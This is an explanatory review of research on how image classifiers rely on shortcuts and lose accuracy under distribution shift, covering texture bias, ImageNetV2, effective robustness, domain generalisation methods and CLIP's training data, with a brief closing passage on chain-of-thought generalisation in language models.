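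Using the hospital as a cue made sense given the training data. An X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, so it helps to know that a patient comes from a hospital where pneumonia is thirty times as common. With the cows and camels, by contrast, the animal alone determines the label, so the grass adds no information. In the hospital case, even a training method that found the best possible classifier for the combined data would use the shortcut. Engineers can prevent this only by changing the data or by specifying in training that the classifier shouldn't use the hospital.

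Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays were an extreme case. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell them apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) trained networks this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same collections but far worse on images from other hospitals, with an AUC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced the networks' answers, and these often included lettering and the borders of the image, outside the lungs. Bayat and colleagues mention another shortcut, whether the patient was standing or lying down.

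In a more recent medical study, Li and colleagues trained standard networks to find tumours in Koh and colleagues' tissue slides from three hospitals. The networks were right on 95.2% of new images from those hospitals and 78.3% of images from another one. Li and colleagues suggest that traces of how each hospital stains and prepares its slides may have caused the drop. That is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't prove it, since tumours at the new hospital might look different or be harder to find. Zech and DeGrave have a stronger case because they looked for the cue itself.

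### Equal scores, different networks

A related problem can appear even without an obvious shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which network an engineer gets may depend on an arbitrary factor, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

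D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random starting point. On the ordinary test set, the standard deviation of their accuracies was about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the photographs, their average accuracy was only about 20%, and the standard deviation was more than two points. They found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies that scored nearly the same on camera types in the training data performed quite differently on a new type.

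An engineer can't use the ordinary test to choose between such networks, because they are equally good on that distribution. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias and, beyond that, on chance. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, many different classifiers separated the two classes perfectly, but the training method reliably favoured one that used the shortcut, so a new random start would lead to the same failure. The differences between D'Amour's networks came from their random starts, so an engineer who trains several copies and tests each on altered images may find a better one.

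### Texture and shape

A network can also rely on an aspect of the object's own appearance that people treat as secondary. The best-known example is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in Germany, which Quanta Magazine covered in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019). The group used a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one of 16 classes and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked a class.

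The measure that came out of this experiment is called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture is the number that match the texture. If a network gives 180 answers that match the shape, 620 that match the texture and 200 that match neither, its shape bias is 180/800, or 22.5%. People in the experiment had a shape bias of about 96%. ResNet-50 had 22%, and the other three networks had between 17% and 43%. Young children are already close to adults: according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), those aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time.

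Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture, so it doesn't measure accuracy. A network that gave nine answers for shape, one for texture and 990 for something else would have a shape bias of 90%, higher than the children's. Shape bias also reveals little about which aspects of shape a network uses. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that many of these tests have examined only an object's outer contour, although its inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape. For that study, the researchers made 120,000 images of three-dimensional models with substituted textures, from many viewpoints.

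Whether texture is a shortcut depends on where the network will be used. Fur is a real property of cats, and a network that recognises cats by their fur will do well on most photographs of them. Unlike a hospital's metal marker, texture is a good cue across a wide range of images, and people use it too. But a network that has learned few other cues will do badly on statues, drawings and silhouettes of cats.

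### Where the preference for texture comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith attribute networks' reliance on texture mostly to how engineers prepare training images. Engineers usually train networks on random crops, so that a network rarely gets the same picture twice. But a small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no recognisable outline, which makes texture the more reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues trained networks with less aggressive cropping and with random colour changes, blur and noise, which interfere with texture more than with shape. These networks classified images by shape in most cases and did better on several kinds of shifted data.

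The design of the network and the training objective had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues could also often recover an image's shape from the activity inside a network that gave texture-based answers, so the network had the shape information but made little use of it. They concluded that the difference between people and networks may come mainly from the images they see. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a shift towards shape in networks guided by language during training, and several other changes to training can also raise shape bias.

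In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues the opposite, that purely feedforward convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their design, and that neither more data nor more varied versions of the same data will fix this. He thinks networks need new designs that combine information from across the whole image. If "texture-biased" refers to the standard measure, the results of Hermann and colleagues are already evidence against him. His position is stronger if it is about global shape. A network that picks "cat" over "elephant" by detecting an ear and a paw can get a perfect shape-bias score without representing how those parts fit together.

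Another reason for caution about repairing networks with altered training images is that the repair may not carry over to other alterations. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks on distorted pictures, then trained networks on such pictures. A network trained on one distortion usually outperformed people on that distortion. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people much like uniform noise, which makes each pixel a little lighter or darker at random. But a network trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on pictures with uniform noise.

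This is a clear example of a network learning to cope with a particular disturbance rather than learning what objects look like underneath. But noise training need not be so narrow. Evgenia Rusak and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with carefully tuned Gaussian noise improved accuracy on many kinds of corruption that the network had not trained on.

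### Silhouettes and small crosses

More recent tests measure the use of global shape directly, on far more networks. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and more than a thousand models on recognising objects from scattered fragments of their outlines. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were badly broken up, while most models did little better than chance.

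In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, which kept an object's shape but removed everything inside it. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual overall shape.

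No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. When recognition depended on overall shape alone, the networks consistently did worse than people, as ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) also reported. Networks trained on both images and text came closer to people overall than ordinary image classifiers did, but this advantage disappeared when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue left.

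In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People could still easily name what the outlines showed. Most of the networks failed completely and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematode worms.

These mistakes are somewhat understandable. All four labels are ImageNet classes, and a picture full of small crosses does look something like chain mail or a window screen. As with the cat in elephant skin, the image contains evidence for two answers, and the researchers treat the answer people give as the correct one. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a weakness, because the networks fell behind even without conflicting texture.

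The researchers think the results matter for self-driving cars and visual prostheses, which have to work in fog, at dusk and when one object partly hides another. Their reason, reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), is that people fall back on the rough silhouette in such conditions. A network that can't do so may well be less reliable there, but the experiment didn't test this. A car's camera in fog still records movement between frames and some colour and texture.

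It is also hard to tell from these results whether the networks lack the right design or the right experience. People passed the test even though it was unfamiliar to them too, since they rarely see cats made of small crosses. But they have a lifetime of experience recognizing shadows, road signs and line drawings, often from the outline alone.

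## How far accuracy falls on changed data

Accuracy falls on deliberately strange pictures, such as outlines filled with small crosses. It also falls on new, ordinary photographs, even when researchers collect them in almost the same way as the old ones.

### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps used to make the original. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to pick out those showing the right kind of object. They kept 10,000 images, ten per class, and tested models from a decade of research. Accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best score on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

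Chance can't explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 images the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point. The drop also doesn't seem to come from overuse of the old test set, which was a more plausible explanation. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to those images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs must differ from the old ones in some small way.

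The models' accuracy depended heavily on the images' selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who picked an image as an example of its class. On the images that workers picked most often, the models scored 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test set. On a sample of images that at least 70% of workers had picked, they scored 3.2 points lower. For ImageNetV2 itself, the researchers matched the selection frequencies to those of the original images, and the models scored 11.8 points lower. All of these photographs came from the same Flickr pool and had correct labels.

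The new images may also have been poorly matched to the original ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that only about ten workers judged each image, so a confusing photograph could get a high selection frequency by luck. This happened more often with the new images because raw Flickr search results contain more confusing photographs than ImageNet, which had already been filtered. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mention that the drop may also come from a difference between the two sets in how many images have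 more than one valid label.

Most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from harder photographs. It still counts somewhat against the networks, because people do about equally well on both test sets, as *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports.

### Noise, odd angles and new hospitals

Other tests change the images much more. For ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) corrupted the original test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They divided a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the results as percentages. AlexNet therefore scores 100, lower scores are better, and ResNet-50 scored about 77.

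ObjectNet changes how the object appears in the scene. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. The pictures include a chair lying on its back and a hammer on a bed. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. Ali Borji later found possible problems with the labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after he accounted for them.

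Scores have risen a great deal since then. DINOv3, a model that Meta released in 2025, reached 88.4% on the original ImageNet test, 81.4% on ImageNetV2 and 79.0% on ObjectNet, with a corruption score of 19.6. It still does worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but the gap is about 7 points instead of 11. Perception Encoder, another Meta model from 2025, learned from images with captions and scored 88.2% on ObjectNet. Both models trained on billions of images, which probably included chairs lying on their backs.

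In the original WILDS experiments by Koh and colleagues, the tumour classifier correctly labelled 93% of tissue images from hospitals in its training data and 70% of those from a new hospital. For satellite photographs, average accuracy fell from about 60% to 53% on images from later years, but accuracy in the worst region fell from 58% to 32%.

The Stanford AI Lab explains that the team only included datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so these figures show how bad a real shift can be rather than what is typical. The team also looked at self-driving cars, policing and computational biology, but either found no large drop there or traced the differences to something other than distribution shift.

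### Accuracy on the line

The drops are surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% of the variation for the satellite photographs.

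The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as deep networks. So did models trained on 1% to 80% of the training images. More data from the same source raised a model's accuracy on both the original and the changed data, but the model stayed on the line.

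Recht and colleagues offer a simple way such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill s. The same holds for a second test set with a different μ and σ, so plotting the models' probit-scaled accuracies on the two sets against each other also gives a straight line. Harder images lower every model's accuracy, but more skilled models still score higher than less skilled ones.

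This explanation does not account for models that rely on shortcuts. It assumes that one number can describe how good a model is, and that assumption fails when one classifier relies on the background and another on the animal.

Where the line holds, an engineer who picks the network with the highest ordinary test score will usually also get the best one for the new data. This answers part of the critique of deep learning, because it means years of competition on ImageNet were not wasted. But the score itself may not carry over, so a hospital can't assume that a tumour classifier with 95% accuracy in the developer's test will reach 95% on its own slides.

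The line also links accuracy on one distribution to accuracy on another, which is the kind of further fact that the weak version of the critique requires. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, whereas the line gives a definite prediction. But drawing the line requires labelled images from the new distribution. Some methods are meant to predict accuracy from unlabelled images instead. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares them and finds that they fail on datasets where the label is strongly linked to an irrelevant attribute in some groups, which is where a warning would be most useful.

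### Effective robustness

A network can do better on shifted data simply because it is better at everything. To separate this from a real gain in robustness, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the ordinary test accuracy of network f, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁.

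For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted a line directly to the percentages: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. The line predicts that a network with 80% on the original test will get 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A network that goes from 85% to 74% scores higher on the new images, but the line predicts 74.2% for it, so its effective robustness is about −0.2 points.

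The same formula predicts 77.9% for DINOv3, so its 81.4% would mean an effective robustness of 3.5 points. But DINOv3 has higher ordinary accuracy than any model used to fit the line. A line drawn on the probit scale through Recht's results gives a figure closer to 2 points. For the strongest current models, effective robustness depends a lot on how one extends the line.

Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness for 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had features intended to make them robust. Most of these features gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions at best weakly predicted robustness on unaltered photographs. Changing the network design didn't help much beyond raising ordinary accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though the gains on ImageNetV2 were small, with a maximum of 2.1 points among the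 accurate models. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero.

A network can also have high effective robustness without being useful. Some networks in the study had trained on images with tiny changes chosen to mislead them. In a test of whether answers stayed correct across neighbouring video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but their accuracy on the hard frames was 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network without this training. They were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy on the hard frames.

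Staying accurate across different kinds of changed data is a demanding standard for networks that imitate human vision. A brain-like circuit that improves accuracy on blurred or noisy images may not improve it at all on images from new cameras or hospitals.

### Where better networks do worse

Under some shifts, accuracy on the changed data doesn't closely follow a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original data. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding simple noise to small photographs also gave a poor fit, with the line explaining only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images.

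In other cases, models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on changed data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of a network for the tissue slides and retrained only the last layer of each many times, for different lengths of time. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The researchers also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten copies and kept only versions trained for the same length of time, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

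Wrong labels can also reverse the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which they had linked the label to the region and corrupted many of the labels. Among networks that had memorised the wrong labels, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data, but the correlation stayed positive among networks whose training stopped before they had memorised everything, as it did when the labels were clean. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, a larger training set raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that fits them all uses more irrelevant details.

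Average accuracy can hide groups of images on which higher accuracy on ordinary data predicts lower accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, and some of those they found made up more than half of the shifted test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that improved overall got worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

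A search for images on which good networks fail is bound to find some, so we learn little from the size of these groups alone. It matters more that many of the groups make sense, as the X-ray example does, and that the researchers tried to separate them from images that are simply hard. A hospital that chooses the network with the best average accuracy may get one that is less accurate than others for a recognisable group of patients.

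### Training methods meant to survive a shift

Researchers have designed many training methods to prevent this drop in accuracy. Most need data from several sources, such as hospitals or countries, with each example labeled by source.

One is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. A classifier that goes by the background should then be 80% confident in the first country and 90% confident in the second, so no single setting is best for both. The shape of the animal means the same thing in both countries. The method therefore looks for features Φ on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment e:

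minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for every e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

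If making the network slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the network gets a penalty. A background classifier with 85% confidence would get a penalty in both countries, since it is too confident in one and not confident enough in the other. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

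minimise max_g R_g(θ) over the weights θ.

If the groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass, a network that relies on the background does terribly on two of them, and training concentrates on those. The choice of groups is crucial. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed reweighting of the groups could produce the same solution as this training. If the groups are just the two countries, the background matches the animal 80 to 90% of the time under any weighting, so relying on the background still helps accuracy.

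Domain-adversarial training adds a second network, which is trained to predict an image's source from the first network's features. The first network is trained to label images correctly while making the source as hard as possible to predict. In principle this removes clues such as a hospital's metal marker, but it can also remove useful information. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than in the other training source. Features that detect pneumonia perfectly would differ between the two sources, so a network that makes the features look alike has to get worse at detecting it.

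### Whether they beat ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing such methods fairly. It had seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, taking each domain in turn. They gave ordinary training and eight rival methods the same network design and the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

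Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for domain-adversarial training, 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 65.5% for worst-group training. The best alternative method averaged 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the earlier published results that the researchers compared it with, probably because they used a larger network, more varied versions of the training images and careful tuning. Much of the reported progress in the field may have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

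The new methods showed more promise on one dataset, which consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both scored about 52%. When they used some data from the test domain to choose, ordinary training scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation 70.2%. Invariant risk minimisation could find better networks, but the usual way of choosing between networks did not select them. As with Just Train Twice on the bird photographs, the improvement depended on knowing something about the new data.

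Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat on these benchmarks, but has cast doubt on the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out what a shift must do to expose a network that relies on a shortcut. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show "accuracy on the line", meaning that networks with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on the changed data. This suggests that the shifts don't make shortcuts misleading. If so, removing shortcuts would do little to improve accuracy on these datasets. They recommend looking for events that change the cues naturally, such as a pandemic.

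Special training can help a lot on data where the shortcut misleads the network. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) introduces a method that uses very few unlabelled images from the new domain. The method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on the Waterbirds photographs and 49.5 points on a celebrity-face task, but only 6.6 points on coloured digits. Most older methods did poorly in the same tests, and some did worse than ordinary training.

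Choosing between models is still difficult when some groups are rare. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two examples in the validation set, which is used to make this choice. A network could get both right by luck, and validation scores were much higher than the final test scores.

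The biggest visible gains have come with stronger starting networks. On the wildlife photographs in DomainBed, ordinary training scored 47.2% in 2020, and the highest score on HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* is 69.6%. The leading entries combine special training methods with larger or more modern networks, some of which had already been trained on far more images, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training methods.

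## Training on far more varied data

A simpler alternative to building networks with human-like vision is to keep the existing design and widen the training data until it covers the situations where people will use them. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

### Learning from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) was trained on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that came with it. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes each image's list similar to the list for its own text and unlike the lists for the other texts in the batch.

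Write uᵢ for the list for image i and vⱼ for the list for caption j, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ/τ, where τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences count. The network's probability that image i belongs with caption j is

p(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

and the loss for image i is −log p(i | i). This is the usual classification loss, with the captions in the batch as the classes. CLIP averages it with the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images.

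To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP does this without training on labelled examples from the dataset used to test it.

CLIP did much better under shift than earlier networks. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by about 6 points instead of the usual 12.

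The same paper suggests that zero-shot models are more robust because they have not trained on ImageNet, so they should not be able to exploit cues that hold only there. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet does reduce CLIP's robustness, though it stays above that of ordinary ImageNet networks. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on shifts other than natural ones.

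### Fifty-two models and ninety people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared many ways of improving on a standard network. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. The images included sketches, silhouettes and pictures that were noisy, low in contrast or rotated. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a mask of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The mask limited how much feedback in the brain could help, which made the comparison with feedforward networks fairer.

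The amount of training data had the biggest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a vision transformer trained on about one million. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people.

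Other changes helped less. Networks trained on unlabeled images were mostly no more robust than standard ones. Training on images with tiny misleading changes raised shape bias but made networks worse on ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. Network design made some difference, since vision transformers beat standard convolutional networks even when both were trained on only a million images.

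Geirhos and colleagues called the result "intellectually disappointing", because neuroscience and cognitive science have produced many ideas for changing the design of networks. People also still did better than the networks on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, strongly blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Overall shape matters most in the majority of these images, and Kato and colleagues also found networks weak on such images five years later. People might have done better on all the sets if they had had more than a fifth of a second to look at each image.

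### Variety or captions

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the captions, the amount of data, the loss, the prompts or the kind of images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations one by one in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the images with this text as captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell roughly on the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on ordinary test data, so the captions added no effective robustness.

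Next, the researchers tried to match CLIP's robustness using almost no language. A CLIP model trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr images scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. They took another network trained on the same images without text and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them, which they had labelled by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

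The loss and the prompts didn't explain the gain either. Networks trained on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Some prompts seemed to increase it, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Miller and colleagues had already ruled out size alone, which left the kind of images as the remaining explanation. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use a huge variety of images without paying anyone to sort them into classes.

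Geirhos and colleagues credited the size of the dataset, but their results don't necessarily contradict this finding. They measured plain accuracy on altered images, which improves when a network gets better at everything. Their larger datasets also differed in content from the smaller ones, so size and variety increased together. For engineers, the finding from Fang and colleagues implies that another million photographs from the same source will probably help less under distribution shift than a million from a new source.

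### Removing the images that resemble the test

A collection of 400 million web images may already include the kinds of images used to test for distribution shift. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. Such sketches are rare in ImageNet but common on the web.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how much this similarity matters. They removed near-duplicates from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, leaving 200 million, and added the ImageNet training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image, then removed every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images and left the collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

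They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. Its accuracy on the sketches was 44.8%, compared with 50.2% without the filtering. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to get about 14%. Training images that closely resembled the test images therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that CLIP generalises well beyond its data, because the filter removed sketches that resembled the test sketches but left most other drawings in place. CLIP could still learn from those drawings how drawings generally depict things, and combine that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

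Several of the same researchers closed this gap a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that a collection filtered against six tests at once still contained around 11 million renditions, the paper's term for drawings, paintings and other images with flat or simplified textures. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build a training set of 57 million images, almost all of them photographs.

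CLIP trained on these photographs scored 17.8% on renditions. When the researchers trained it on 57 million random LAION images instead, it scored 39.6%, although it did slightly worse on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.8% and hardly changed the score on photographs. Leaving out renditions lowered the score on them by about the same proportion with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is little sign that more photographs would have closed the gap.

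The later study is the better test of whether CLIP can handle a new style. Its results are compatible with those of the earlier study, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present it as a direct challenge. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having trained on closely similar sketches, as long as it has trained on many other drawings. If it has trained on no drawings of any kind, it loses more than half its accuracy on them.

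### Does scale answer the critique?

Training on broad data helps largely because the training set then includes inputs that would otherwise be unfamiliar. In Koh and colleagues' terms, sketches are a new domain for a network trained only on photographs. The filtered LAION collection is at least 7.9% renditions, such as sketches, which amounts to about 16 million images, more than twelve times the size of the ImageNet training set. For CLIP, a sketch test is therefore closer to a subpopulation shift, because sketches are already in the training data and are only more common in the test.

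On this view, CLIP's success supports the weak version of the critique. A high score on photographs did not show that a network could recognise drawings, and the most effective fix was to train on drawings. But developers don't need a network that generalises to every possible distribution if they can collect training data that covers almost everything users will show it.

The evidence supports the strong version less well. CLIP trained without renditions still classified 17.8% of them correctly, on tests with so many classes that guessing would score about 1% or less. A few renditions may have slipped past the filter, but they are unlikely to explain all of this accuracy. The researchers also found that networks trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP trained only on photographs was as robust as CLIP trained on everything when tested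 on unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet's household objects at odd angles.

Models trained on web data still struggle with rare concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that each equal gain in accuracy on a concept requires multiplying the number of training examples of that concept. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, adding another five takes 10,000 examples. Accuracy was much lower on concepts with no examples. Web data is therefore likely to help more with cartoons of cats than with tissue slides from a particular hospital, because few people post such slides online.

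### Language models and chains of reasoning

Researchers are having the same argument about large language models, which learn to predict text. Many solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this works only when the problem resembles the training data.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models trained on, so the researchers trained their own from scratch on an artificial task. Each problem is a short string of letters and two operations to apply in turn. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so NOPQ becomes OPQN. The model has to write out the intermediate result and the answer.

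The models got the whole chain right every time on familiar combinations of operations. But when they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got only 0.01% of the chains entirely right. In that test, they wrote the correct steps but gave wrong final answers. In another, they wrote the wrong steps but always reached the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to get back to four.

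Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on the error under shift:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n).

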